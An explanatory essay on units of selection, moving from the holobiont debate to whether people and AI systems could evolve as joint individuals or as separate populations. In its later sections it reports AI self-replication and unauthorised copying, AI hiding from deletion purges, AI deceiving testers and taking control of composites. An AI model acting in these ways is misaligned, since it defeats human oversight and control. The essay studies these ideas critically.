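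Once every animal has these mutations, one with the bacterium might still raise six young, but one without it might raise only one. An experimenter who compares the two may conclude that the bacterium provides an enormous benefit. In a sense it does, because removing it now does enormous harm. But the animals are no more successful than their ancestors were before the dependence evolved. The bacterium has not changed, and it could even have started as a mild parasite.

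Moran and Sloan apply this reasoning to the finding that the vertebrate gut needs microbes to develop normally. They compare it with plants that use day length to time their flowering. Such a plant might never flower under constant artificial light, but day length did not evolve to help plants. Their other example is the choanoflagellates, single-celled relatives of animals, some of which form colonies in response to a bacterial molecule. The choanoflagellates may have evolved to use the molecule as a cue without the bacteria evolving to provide one.

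Dependence can also arise from the loss of genes. *Holobionts and the Ecology of Organisms* (Skillings, 2016) draws on the Black Queen Hypothesis to explain how. Many microbes leak useful substances, and neighbours that can rely on the leak save energy by losing the genes for making those substances. After enough such losses, the members of a community may be unable to live apart, although selection has acted only on each of them separately. Evolution can also reduce dependence, as in laboratory populations of fruit flies that evolved to rely less on their gut microbes when kept on a poor diet.

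The argument undermines the step from "the host needs the microbe" to "the two are adapted to each other". Germ-free mice, for example, suffer far worse *Listeria* infections, but the ordinary gut bacteria that keep *Listeria* out may simply be defending their own food supply. A history of one-sided dependence can't account for *Buchnera*, however, which has itself changed in ways that serve the aphid. The argument also does not affect Lloyd's interactor claim, which does not depend on how the need arose.

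### The parallel with group selection

Biologists have had a similar argument about groups within a single species. Some early supporters of group selection thought that herds of grazing animals had evolved to spare their pasture so that later generations would have enough to eat. But within a herd, greedy animals can outbreed restrained ones. If restrained animals raise two young each and greedy ones raise three, a greedy tenth of the herd becomes a seventh after one generation, and that share keeps growing even though the whole herd will eventually go hungry.

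Moran and Sloan see the same gap in the hologenome concept. A healthy host may benefit all its microbes, but something has to stop microbes that take more than their share from spreading. Within a species, selection on groups works best when members are close relatives or police one another. A cow and its bacteria are not close relatives, so a holobiont would have to rely on policing by the host or on ties that make the partners reproduce together.

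The parallel with group selection is a good reason not to assume that holobionts have adaptations of their own, but not a reason to think they can't have them. Experiments later confirmed selection among groups, so the parallel is also a reason not to dismiss a level of selection before anyone has tested it.

### Hosts and microbes as a community

The critics instead treat a host and its microbes as an ecological community. Each adapts to the other as part of its environment, just as the host adapts to the climate and its predators. Douglas and Werren emphasise that such a community can include both parasites and helpful partners, and both inherited and newly acquired microbes. They think biologists can study it with the existing tools of ecology, genetics and evolutionary biology.

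Skillings uses corals as an example. Reef-building corals house algae that feed them by photosynthesis, and one coral can hold several types at once. In normal water, young corals with clade C algae grow two to three times as fast as those with clade D. In hot water, where corals tend to expel their algae, clade D does better because it tolerates heat. Corals can change the mix as conditions change. The same alga can help its host in a heatwave and hold it back afterwards, and some biologists suspect that the coral harms its algae by farming them. Most of the fungi and viruses in a coral are probably parasites. It seems more informative to describe a coral and its microbes as a community of species with shifting relations than as one individual.

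When partners switch, what happens to a holobiont can also differ from what happens to its members. Skillings imagines two corals, A and B, that house algae C and D respectively, and then has the algae trade places. If one identifies a holobiont by its particular partners, both original holobionts have ceased to exist, yet all four lineages are alive and may reproduce. Treating each coral as the same holobiont as before avoids this result but gives the coral a special status. Skillings thinks people do this mainly because hosts are large and microbes are small. From an evolutionary point of view, the alga's lineage counts for as much as the coral's. For the same reason, he denies that a doctor who passes a bacterium to a newborn is a parent of the baby holobiont. He thinks holobionts formed in this way have no parents.

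Leftwich (2018) raises a related doubt about microbes that influence which hosts can breed together, as bacteria seemed to do in the fruit flies raised on molasses and starch. An evolved association between a host and one microbe might have this effect without making every other microbe on the host part of the same evolutionary unit. Many of those other microbes can live elsewhere, where they face quite different selection pressures.

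The critics can accept Lloyd and Wade's point that microbes, unlike salty soil, can evolve in response to the host, because they already use coevolution in their own explanations. Wolves evolve in response to deer, and no one considers a wolf and a deer a single unit of selection. The excess of successful pairings is harder for the critics to explain. Where offspring partly inherit this excess, the community view is incomplete unless ecologists also track which partners occur together, which nothing prevents them from doing.

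### Did the critics attack a straw man?

Theis and colleagues replied to Moran and Sloan that they had not made the holobiont the primary unit of selection, and that the hologenome concept had never required coevolution or vertical transmission. They treat "holobiont" and "hologenome" as structural terms, like "chromosome". They argue that two genes can belong to the same genome without having coevolved, so they see no reason to exclude microbes from a hologenome for not having coevolved with their host.

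This argument works as a defence of the definition, but the definition was not in dispute, and Moran and Sloan had themselves called it "non-controversial". The comparison with genes supports the evolutionary claim less well. As Douglas and Inkpen point out, genes that have not adapted to each other still reach the offspring through a shared system of inheritance, but many microbes do not.

The two sides largely agree about phylosymbiosis. Theis and colleagues accept that biologists have used "coevolution" too freely, and say that some of their group coined "phylosymbiosis" partly to name the pattern without presuming a cause. But they argue that the pattern matters for selection, because if host genes affect which microbes settle, differences between communities are partly heritable and selection can act on them. The critics could answer that the inherited part is then in the host's genes,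 so selection on hosts may be enough to explain the result.

The texts differ on whether the critics invented the strong evolutionary claim. Skillings quotes the 2008 proposal as calling the holobiont "a unit of selection in evolution", which fits the reply. But Moran and Sloan quote its originators as writing "the unit of natural selection in evolution", and Skillings found that a 2011 paper by Feldhaar on insects also uses "the unit of selection". None of these passages contains the word "primary", but a reader could fairly take "the unit" to mean something close to it.

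The reply narrowed the evolutionary claim but did not withdraw it. Two days after it appeared, two of its signatories, Rosenberg and Zilber-Rosenberg, again called the holobiont with its hologenome a level of selection in *Microbes Drive Evolution of Animals and Plants* (2016). *The holobiont as a unit of selection*, a web page from the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis research project, presents the holobiont as an interactor and in many cases a reproducer. In a June 2026 public comment on Douglas and Inkpen's preprint, another signatory, Scott Gilbert, wrote that selection acts on the holobiont "team" rather than the individual players, a stronger claim than any in the reply he had signed.

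The reply therefore deals with the word "primary" but not with the demand for evidence. Moran and Sloan hold that the holobiont is the primary unit in some cases and not in others, which is fairly close to the view of Theis and colleagues that it depends on the trait. Theis and colleagues also list as open questions how often hosts inherit complex communities of microbes, and whether changes in the microbes alone can produce a response to selection on a host's traits. On the second question they cite early signs from artificial selection, in which an experimenter chooses the hosts that do best and gives their microbes to the next batch. Such experiments can show that communities of microbes respond to selection when someone passes them on, but in the wild the hosts would have to pass them on themselves.

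## The case that people and their AI systems are selected together

The case for human–AI composites begins with what biologists call *ecological scaffolding*. Rainey argued in 2023 that outside conditions can make a collection of separate things vary, reproduce and inherit as a group before the group can do so on its own. The group may then evolve its own means of doing these things and stop needing outside help. An experimenter who passes microbes from one batch of hosts to the next provides this kind of help.

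Rainey's example is a pond full of single-celled microbes that have used up most of the oxygen below the surface. A cell that settles on a reed can grow at the surface, where oxygen is plentiful, and its descendants form a mat around the reed. Eventually the mat becomes too heavy and collapses, and a cell drifting in from another mat takes over the empty reed. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, and each new mat descends from a single cell of an older one, so mats have parents and offspring even though the cells have no inborn ability to form a larger organism. Mats that last longer have more chances to colonise other reeds, and selection can come to favour cells that grow slowly and put resources into making glue. Rainey also reports an experiment with red and green bacteria in which selection on whole communities outweighed selection on cells.

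Law, custom and religion give people many more ways to impose such conditions than a pond offers, so Rainey considers a transition involving people and AI "imminently realizable".

### A device passed from parent to child

Rainey's thought experiment adds one rule to present-day life: every person must have an AI device, and when someone has a child, the contents of the parent's device must be copied onto a new device for the child. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. The devices also vary, because each learns from a different user, but without the rule they have no offspring. Reliable copying from parent to child is enough to give the person and the device a shared line of descent, even if nothing enters the human body or genome.

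Rainey gives no worked case, but an inherited illness can illustrate the rule. Suppose a woman has a hereditary heart condition, and over twenty years her device has learned which drugs suit her and which symptoms she shouldn't ignore. Each of her children has an even chance of inheriting the condition. Under the rule, a child who inherits it also gets a device that can already manage it. Without the rule, the child would be no more likely than any other to start life with a suitable device. The rule therefore keeps successful pairings of genes and data together, as passing a bacterium from mother to young does in Lloyd and Wade's account of holobionts.

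Some transmission of this sort already happens. Parents give their children old phones with the apps and information still on them, and a child with a new phone often gets the parents' subscriptions. Phones also affect how people fare by influencing whom they meet, what they buy and how they look after their health. But parents can now choose what to pass on, and many pass on nothing.

At first, the devices would depend on people, but people could live without the devices. Rainey expects selection on the partnership to change this quickly. If families whose lives fit closely around their devices raise more children, later generations will rely on the devices more, and parents may go on copying the devices even if the law lapses. He sees little difference in principle between this and the early stages of the complex cell.

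A government could pass the rule next year, but the selection that followed would be slow. Suppose one kind of person–device pair makes up half the population and raises 10 per cent more children than the rest, and every child inherits the parents' kind. The share of that kind reaches 72 per cent after ten generations, or about 250 years. Today's devices and the companies that supply them seem very unlikely to last that long. Rainey's word "imminently" therefore fits the start of the process much better than its results.

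The rule would also give great power to whoever enforced it. Rainey worries that a state or religious group could interfere with the data as it passes between generations, so that every child's device served its aims. He also thinks passing on data from one parent would probably work better than passing it on from both, because mitochondria normally come from one parent and inheriting them from both could bring the two sets into conflict.

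### The same test for microbiomes and hammers

Rainey applies the same test to microbes. If a mother passed her microbiome to her baby at birth and no microbes moved in afterwards, he writes, people and their microbiomes would evolve as units of selection, as some insects do with the bacteria they inherit. He adds that medical practice could bring people closer to this by making the inheritance of microbes more reliable.

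Rainey is closer to the critics of the hologenome than to Lloyd on what a unit of selection requires. A person and their gut bacteria digest food together, but that counts for little on Rainey's test as long as the bacteria come largely from elsewhere. He is more hopeful about devices because copying a file is routine, whereas keeping outside bacteria out of a child for life would be close to impossible.

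One objection is that the argument would apply equally well to hammers. They extend what people can do and sometimes affect whether people survive, and people pass on their designs, which evolve in response to use. Rainey grants nearly all of this, and even allows that people and hammers deserve consideration as a possible unit. But he replies that an AI device, unlike a hammer, which can hardly respond to its user, learns from its user and prompts the user to act in turn. People and AI devices could therefore come to depend on each other much faster.

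That reply is about speed and does not exclude hammers. A society that required parents to give each child a copy of the family hammer would meet Rainey's conditions, even if very little evolved. His later answer, in an October 2025 draft of *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, is that people must remake tools such as hammers and ploughs in each generation, so people and their tools never form a line of parents and offspring. This answer works for most tools, though a grandfather's hammer can last for a century without anyone remaking it. The heirloom is still not copied, so three grandchildren cannot each inherit it.

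A family recipe book is a harder case because each child can copy it, add notes and pass on the new version, and a good book might even help a family survive a famine. AI seems to differ from older artefacts in degree, since an AI configuration holds far more information, affects more decisions and changes with every use. That difference may be enough for Rainey's argument, because selection needs a lot of heritable variation to build anything complicated.

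*Cognition spaces* (2026) approaches the pairing of one person with one AI system differently, starting from the ideas that people pass among themselves. For most of history, these ideas could persist only in human minds and institutions, which limited them to what people could remember and cared to repeat. AI loosens that limit, and ideas that spread through it may no longer serve human interests closely. The paper compares this to transposable elements multiplying when larger genomes gave them room. It suggests that over long periods the human–AI pair could become a new unit of selection. However, the spread of ideas does not mean that the pair has offspring, and a rule like Rainey's would still be needed to supply them.

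### Societies and a shared AI system

In 2023 Rainey was far more doubtful about whole societies. One society can expand and replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in parts of Britain. Societies do not produce daughter societies the way a beehive produces daughter hives that resemble it. A government could try to make groups of people reproduce like this by assigning people to groups, forbidding marriage and movement between them, and splitting each group that reached a set target. But individuals would gain by breaking such burdensome rules, so Rainey thinks the groups would stop being units of selection as soon as enforcement ended.

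Two years later Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg again wrote about society as a whole, this time including AI. They describe a single AI system, embedded in institutions all over the world, that advises people, mediates between them and learns from them. It does not copy itself, although it probably alters its own code in response to feedback. It need not arise from design alone, because competition and economic pressure could favour whatever AI was best at persisting and at coordinating people.

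In Bownds's summary of the paper, many culture–AI hybrids compete instead. A research group at another German institute, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, similarly considers it likely in *Superminds* that competition among hybrid human–machine collectives will shape future human progress.

Selection on human–AI composites requires several composites that differ. A worldwide system that included everyone would be the only member of its population, so it could change and persist but would have no rival to outdo. If ten countries each had their own AI system, there would be a population of ten, and some countries might prosper because of their system, but they would still lack offspring. A country that conquered its neighbour and installed its own AI there would have grown rather than reproduced, unless the neighbour later became independent and kept the system.

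Rainey and Hochberg's main precedent is the origin of the complex cell. The two microbes that formed it probably began in a loose, opportunistic association, and may even have been enemies. Over time they came to depend on each other, and one ended up inside the new structure they had formed. Rainey and Hochberg suggest that a similar development could end with a decentralised AI acting as an information centre for human behaviour, memory and decisions, while people supplied reproduction, energy and bodies.

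They also point out that the comparison fails on ancestry. Both microbes had long, separate ancestries before they met, but AI has none, because people made it out of language, institutions and machines. It is more like agriculture or language, which changed human evolution without ever having been independent organisms. This matters for selection because the microbes' association only had to tie together two existing cycles of reproduction, whereas in the human–AI case one of the cycles does not exist yet.

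*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release about the paper, calls the idea speculative but lists early signs of it. AI systems already influence people's choice of partners, their careers and their access to education. People train AI, which then affects how people behave. As people rely more on AI for memory and decisions, they may find it harder to manage without it.

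These are signs of dependence, which can become very deep without creating a new individual. A driver may be lost without a navigation system, yet the system stays entirely outside the driver's mind. Shi ranks human–AI relations on five levels, from using a tool for a single task to sharing a system of memory and thought. The second level, reliable support for remembering and organising information, is common today, but nobody has established a case of the fifth. Shi adds that people and AI could become more integrated in their thinking without producing a new unit of selection.

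### Three routes from tool to partner

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey addresses AI's unusual origin by asking what happens when a lineage produces its new partner from within instead of meeting it outside. He calls a transition that starts this way "autogenic". Usually no transition follows. A duplicated gene, for example, may take on a new function but stays part of the organism in which it arose.

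Transmissible cancers show that something made within an organism can become a lineage of its own. The best-known ones occur in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish such as clams. Each began as ordinary body cells that escaped the controls on growth, then spread from one animal to another, accumulating mutations over many generations. These lineages still harm their hosts. Rainey argues that under other conditions such a lineage could become part of its host's reproduction. He cites microbial experiments in which mutant cells that had exploited a group became its means of producing new groups.

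He then describes three ways AI might follow a comparable course. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, the paper explains how to recognise such a transition and does not predict that it will happen. The institute lists the topic for a workshop in Plön in November 2026.

AI might persist without reproducing, as Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly do. Developers retrain the models and carry the changes that work into the next version. A model can therefore improve cumulatively without having offspring, somewhat as a single coral colony might improve by taking in hardier algae. Such AI could alter which people do well and have children, and so act as a scaffold for selection on people and AI together, although the combination itself would not reproduce.

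In a borderline case, institutions might allow people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. A family's continuation would then depend on the system, even though the system never copied itself. According to Rainey's draft of the paper, such a composite has a rudimentary heredity. According to the published version, it moves toward a transition but remains largely outside full evolutionary individuality.

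AI could also come to reproduce by itself, forming lineages that vary and evolve. People and these lineages could then become partners, as two microbes did, if each did better with the other. Rainey regards this as a standard egalitarian transition, with the usual danger that the partners' interests diverge. The definition of reproduction is also least clear on this route. If an engineer copies an AI agent, changes its instructions and deletes the original, one could call the result either an offspring or a repaired version of the same agent.

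*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of such lineages, which suggests that their fates and people's could be linked without the two becoming one individual. In the model, AI lineages benefit from people who restore them, and people can direct this help in a way that keeps AI aligned with human interests. But the lineages may evolve to need less restoration, and people who make the effort to direct their help may lose out to people who don't. Selection can then leave AI doing some useful work, but not enough to stop the human population from shrinking as AI becomes more abundant. A smaller human population in turn weakens AI reproduction and makes AI more vulnerable to shocks. Wolves and deer depend on each other's numbers in a comparable way without having joint offspring.

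The remaining possibility is AI that becomes part of how people develop, as in the thought experiment about inherited devices. In the draft, Rainey called this a "synthetic endosymbiosis", after bacteria that live inside other organisms' cells. He considers it the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, because parents would pass on a partner that their own lineage had made. Language comes fairly close, since nearly every child acquires one and human society depends on it. However, the draft points out that languages have no evolutionary interests apart from those of their speakers.

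A composite that reproduces can arise in two of these ways, either when AI lineages that already reproduce become tied to human ones or when people inherit AI from their parents. Rainey thinks both could lead to the same kind of individual. The paper's general test is whether composites have a "parent–offspring map", meaning that each can be traced to an earlier composite that it resembles.

Real systems may combine the possibilities, because an AI system has parts with different histories. Suppose a million families use one vendor's model, and each family passes its configuration, meaning its stored memory and instructions, to its children. The model persists without reproducing, while the configurations are inherited. Rainey does not separate the model from the configuration, but applying his test seems to require it. The AI system could contribute to differences among families only through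 their configurations, so selection would act on people together with their configurations, and the shared model would be more like a common climate.

### Firms and teams

Economists described competition between firms in evolutionary terms long before anyone proposed adding AI. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter treated a firm's routines, its settled ways of doing things, as the counterpart of genes. A freight company, for example, has routines for quoting prices, hiring drivers and answering complaints. Companies with profitable routines grow, so those routines account for more of the industry's business. In *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010), Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen described routines as replicators and firms as interactors, the terms that Hull and Lloyd use for organisms. Selection may also act above and below the level of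 the firm. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes employees within teams, teams within divisions, divisions within corporations, and firms within industries, with success depending on several of these levels at once.

In this older view, routines can spread without the firm having offspring. A dispatcher who changes jobs may take a good scheduling method along, and a rival firm may copy it. Much of what makes a company work is divided among people who have learned to work together, and teaching all of it to a new workforce is slow and expensive.

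*Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that AI could remove this obstacle. If a firm's routines, accumulated knowledge, training methods and decision-making all resided in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system into a new setting, where it would recruit and train new people. The new firm would resemble the old one because of what it had inherited. The market would then favour the combinations of business and AI that most reliably produced descendants like themselves. Rainey expects that employees would keep their jobs to the extent that they complied with the AI's routines and decisions.

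The freight company from the opening example would have offspring if it used its AI configuration to set up nine independent companies in other ports. One might then adapt its routines to refrigerated goods and another to dangerous chemicals, and each could fail without making the others fail. If the refrigerated business did well and founded companies of its own, its version of the routines would spread. A branch controlled by head office would not count as offspring, because head office could rescue it or overwrite its configuration.

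Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* develops the same idea in a short abstract. The organisations in the title can replicate, and people and AI agents work together in them like colleagues. Schönfeldt names three conditions for a transition. Something must bind the members together, the collectives must form lines of parents and offspring, and closer dependence must make membership more advantageous. He argues that such businesses could meet all three. Their AI agents learn from employees and can copy themselves into a new organisation, which hires people where it still needs them. Organisations that fail to acquire enough resources cannot replicate. If mixed organisations also outperform those staffed only by people, which he expects once agents are advanced enough, competition will favour them.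 He thinks political and religious organisations might follow a similar course.

Schönfeldt calls these results preliminary, and they come from theoretical analysis without data on actual firms. The abstract is also not independent support for Rainey's argument. Rainey's October 2025 draft did not discuss firms, and the published paper includes thanks to Schönfeldt for ideas about how business structures might support higher-level selection.

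Franchises would be a natural place to look for evidence, although neither author mentions them. A restaurant chain copies its menu, layout and training manual into hundreds of outlets, which have different owners and can go bankrupt separately. But the chain usually forbids its outlets to change the recipe or found outlets of their own, so they vary little and have few descendants. AI might make the copying cheaper without changing any of this, and a vendor or parent company would often have good commercial reasons to keep such restrictions.

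Schönfeldt's condition about binding the members together seems the hardest of the three for a firm to meet. Employees can resign, and their children don't inherit their posts. A new firm gets its AI configuration from the parent firm but its people from the local labour market. Similarly, a squid inherits its genes from its parents but acquires its glowing bacteria from the surrounding water. This comparison goes beyond what either author claims, but it suggests that in a reproducing firm the AI would correspond to the host, and the employees to symbionts acquired anew in each generation.

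Teams could go through a similar process much faster, with their firm as the scaffold. This again extends Rainey's reasoning. Suppose a company has 40 sales teams, and every year it closes the 20 that sell least and starts 20 new ones, each with a copy of a surviving team's configuration. If four teams start with a configuration that always puts them in the top half, there will be 8 such teams after one year, 16 after two, 32 after three and 40 after four. A family lineage would need centuries for a comparable change. However, the new teams have new members, so only the configuration is passed on. If that configuration does equally well with any staff, the company is in effect selecting software.

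### Which partner would be in control

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* warns against the common assumption that people would control any composite they helped to create because they made the AI. In every known transition the parts lost much of their autonomy, and in the complex cell the microbe that became the mitochondrion lost far more than the one that gave rise to the nucleus. Once selection acts on the whole, it makes no difference which part came first or made the other. The part best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and information could take control, and Rainey thinks this might be the AI. People would then be like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

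Hochberg describes the same prospect more calmly. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release, he says that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since in many earlier transitions the parts also lost their autonomy, and those transitions led to more complex and stable forms of life. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual* (2025) reports that he and Rainey find it hard to predict whether the transition would be adaptive. They want people to study past transitions to steer this one toward cooperation while keeping human agency.

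Hochberg's reassurance is incomplete, because the stability of a complex cell is little evidence that the change was good for the microbe that became the mitochondrion. People, unlike mitochondria, have wishes that a larger unit can frustrate. A firm might last longer and found more companies because its employees have less say in what it does. Selection on firms would then favour giving employees less say, whatever they thought of it.

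The seriousness of the warning depends partly on the scale. In Rainey's example of the inherited device, parents still decide whether there will be another generation, and a device that made its users unwilling or unable to have children would disappear with them. A firm whose AI founds new companies and staffs them with strangers doesn't depend on any particular family in this way. It needs workers, but it could replace all of them and still produce offspring companies.

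## The case that selection acts on models, people or firms separately

If a freight company founds new companies with copies of its AI configuration, the process can be described in three ways that treat people and AI as separate units rather than as a composite. The AI may have spread by means of the companies. Managers may have chosen software that suited them, as a farmer chooses a bull. Or the business may have done well and taken its AI along, as it would its lorries. All three descriptions have defenders.

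### AI systems as the evolving population

The novelist Samuel Butler speculated in 1863 that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the idea more rigorous by applying Lewontin's conditions to AI systems. There are many of them, they differ in fitness, and some of their features are kept while others disappear. Hendrycks treats people and AI as competitors rather than as parts of one individual. He expected companies and governments to adopt whichever AI agents best helped them beat their rivals, and to hand over more and more decisions. *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), a philosophical reply by Boudry and Friederich, quotes his prediction that such agents will "tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

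In *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry ask under what conditions AI would really begin to evolve. Steels works on AI. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Szathmáry helped found the theory of major transitions. The paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In its *breeder* scenario, people set the standard of success and control which systems reproduce. In its *ecosystem* scenario, nobody sets the standard, and whatever helps a system spread counts as success.

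Experiments with digital organisms give some idea of what an ecosystem would produce. In Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for a computer's memory and processing time over many generations. Nobody rewarded any particular behaviour, but parasites appeared, and then parasites of the parasites. These programs were far simpler than a language model. Müller and colleagues infer that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. A press release on their paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

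Attempts to delete a population of self-copying programs could make it harder to stop. Suppose a million copies are running on the internet, and 100 of them carry a change that helps them hide. A purge deletes 999 in every 1,000 ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. About 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones survive, so the hidden kind rises from 0.01 per cent of the population to nearly 5 per cent. If the survivors multiply back to a million and the purge is repeated, the hidden kind will make up about 96 per cent of what is left. Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics. They conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI has to be complete, because partial control favours AI that can escape it.

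Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) do not claim that AI has already reached this stage. In *Reply to Boudry*, they cite work in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt and language models exploited weaknesses in other machines to make unauthorised copies. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think the abilities make an ecosystem possible. But Lewontin's conditions require more than copying. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses copy themselves without varying, so selection has little to act on.

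The members of such a population could be agents rather than models. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess the whole system of agents around a model and to set measurable thresholds for when that system has become able to evolve. The agents could evolve through their instructions and memories even if the model never changed.

### Developers as breeders

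GPT-5 came from people deciding what to build, keep and release, not from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI to domesticated animals. They use biologists' most common criterion for domestication, which is whether people control reproduction. By this criterion, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates.

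Hendrycks sets aside the difference between breeding and wild selection because both meet Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich agree that both meet them but argue that the difference determines which traits to expect. A wild dog that fights for food might raise four pups while a timid one raises two. A breeder who wants family pets can reverse the result by letting only the timid dog breed. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind.

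Boudry and Friederich also use Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI differs from the textbook case in many of them. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, whereas organisms depend mostly on small random ones, and companies borrow improvements from their rivals, so lineages mix. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that the people doing the selecting have foresight.

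Domestication does not make AI safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI for how well it kills. The claim is only that an AI's traits will depend on what its breeders want, and that most developers, customers and regulators do not want an AI that seeks power.

Companies in a race might not be able to act on such wishes. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation became safer under strong competition because passengers and regulators demanded safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI has far more uses than an aircraft and that engineers understand it less well. But for most of history, breeders still chose which plants to grow, although they knew nothing about DNA and their potato varieties sometimes turned poisonous.

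Müller and colleagues think the comparison with animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers selected for coat colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect whether people can control a cow. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may well affect whether people can control it. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that decades of selection for better chess programs have not made them harder to control. This example is weak because a chess program, however good, can only choose chess moves, whereas an agent that writes code and operates other computers can affect where software runs. His better point is that greater ability does not by itself bring a drive to escape.

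Müller and colleagues also object that testers have to judge a complex AI system by its outward behaviour. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault, and the developer may then base the next model on this one. But selection favours the fault only if it helps the models that carry it get chosen, as a tendency to deceive testers might. Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI system with selfish aims could hide them from its developers, but reply that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They add that a Darwinian account needs deception to build up over many generations without developers managing to select against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

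Some methods, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, are hard to classify. This program picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version of it and tests the result. The new versions can also become better at improving themselves. Müller and colleagues see the program as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry counts it as breeding because people wrote the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

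Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, and hobbyists, advertisers and criminals all prefer different versions. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than farming. Boudry compares it to medieval crops, which thousands of farmers shaped without a common plan. He considers a criminal who keeps the version that best evades filters a breeder too, though a malicious one. A version might also spread because people can't stop opening it. They choose it every time, but none of them set out to make AI habit-forming. Darwin described a similar middle ground in domestic animals, which he called "unconscious selection". Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug. Boudry thinks such questions only redescribe human preferences, much as one could say that a spaniel's genes trick people by giving it floppy ears.

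### AI as a tool of people, firms and societies

Ploughs and railways changed which people and nations prospered without becoming part of a new organism. AI may be doing the same. If so, the units of selection are still people, firms or societies, though it remains an open question which of these qualify.

In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) argues that human society is becoming an individual. He tracks the largest political unit of each period over the last 12,000 years, using three measures that increased in earlier transitions. Two of these are size and specialisation. Size rose from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Specialisation rose too: hunter-gatherers had perhaps two to four roles, the first Mesopotamian cities had more than ten crafts, and a modern list of American occupations has 5,412 entries.

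Carmel calls his third measure *inseparability*, the inability of members to leave and survive on their own. A few hunter-gatherers could leave their band and start another because they had most of the skills they needed, but a few city residents could not do the same. Carmel reasons that once people are inseparable from their society, their fate depends entirely on the society's, so selection on persons weakens and the society becomes the primary unit of selection.

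Selection can act on individual people even if they can't live outside society, because they still differ in how many children they raise within it. They also don't depend on one particular society, since the subjects of a fallen empire can become subjects of the next one.

Carmel's evidence also strengthens Rainey's objection that societies expand and replace one another without leaving offspring societies. Boudry and Friederich similarly class empires as a marginal case of natural selection, because empires grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. A band that split in two did leave an offspring society, and the Polynesians who settled Easter Island may have founded another. But Greek colonies around the Mediterranean kept up relations with their parent societies, and Carmel does not count them as separate. Societies therefore seem to have become worse at reproducing as their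 members became more dependent on them. This differs from the evolution of animals, in which bodies gained the ability to have offspring as their cells lost independence.

Carmel recognises that human societies have developed nothing like the division between members that reproduce and members that do not, which is the earliest specialisation in the animals and insect colonies he compares. He adopts the biologist Eva Jablonka's suggestion that a cultural transition does not need differential reproduction, because a society can become more complex when its members change their behaviour. Societies may change this way, but this explanation involves no selection among societies, so it gives no reason to call them units of selection.

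According to *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the biologist Daniel McShea gives four reasons for thinking that people have not gone through such a transition, are not going through one and are unlikely to do so soon. The editors, including Carmel, put his paper last in the issue to stress how speculative the subject still is. Some facts in Carmel's own paper also suggest that McShea is right. People can change occupation several times in a lifetime. Unlike a liver cell, which belongs to one body, a person also belongs to several groups at once, such as a nation, an employer and a church, and none of these need contain the others.

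Firms are better candidates, because a firm can found another firm. But the holobiont debate includes an argument that a host can come to need a microbe that never evolved to help it. With few changes, this argument applies to firms too, though none of the works discussed here applies it to them. Suppose a freight company earns £1 million a year and employs 20 people to plan its routes. A vendor's general-purpose model can plan the routes equally well for the same cost, so the company switches to it, dismisses the planners and loses their methods. It still earns £1 million a year. If the vendor then withdraws the model, the company can't deliver anything for months. Someone who studied the shutdown might conclude that the model had been very valuable to the company, although the company was no better off with the model than it had been with the planners.

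This company depends on the model, but the vendor has not selected the model for the company's success either. The vendor may have 10,000 customers and keep whichever version brings in the most revenue overall. If a new version works better for hospitals and worse for freight, the vendor may release it anyway and leave the company to adapt.

This argument works less well for the AI configuration, which the company has built up to suit itself. When a manager keeps the instructions that make money and drops those that lose it, the manager is selecting for the company's success. But that selection is among instructions inside one company, and it does not make the company and its AI a unit that competes with others.

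### How a defender of composites can reply

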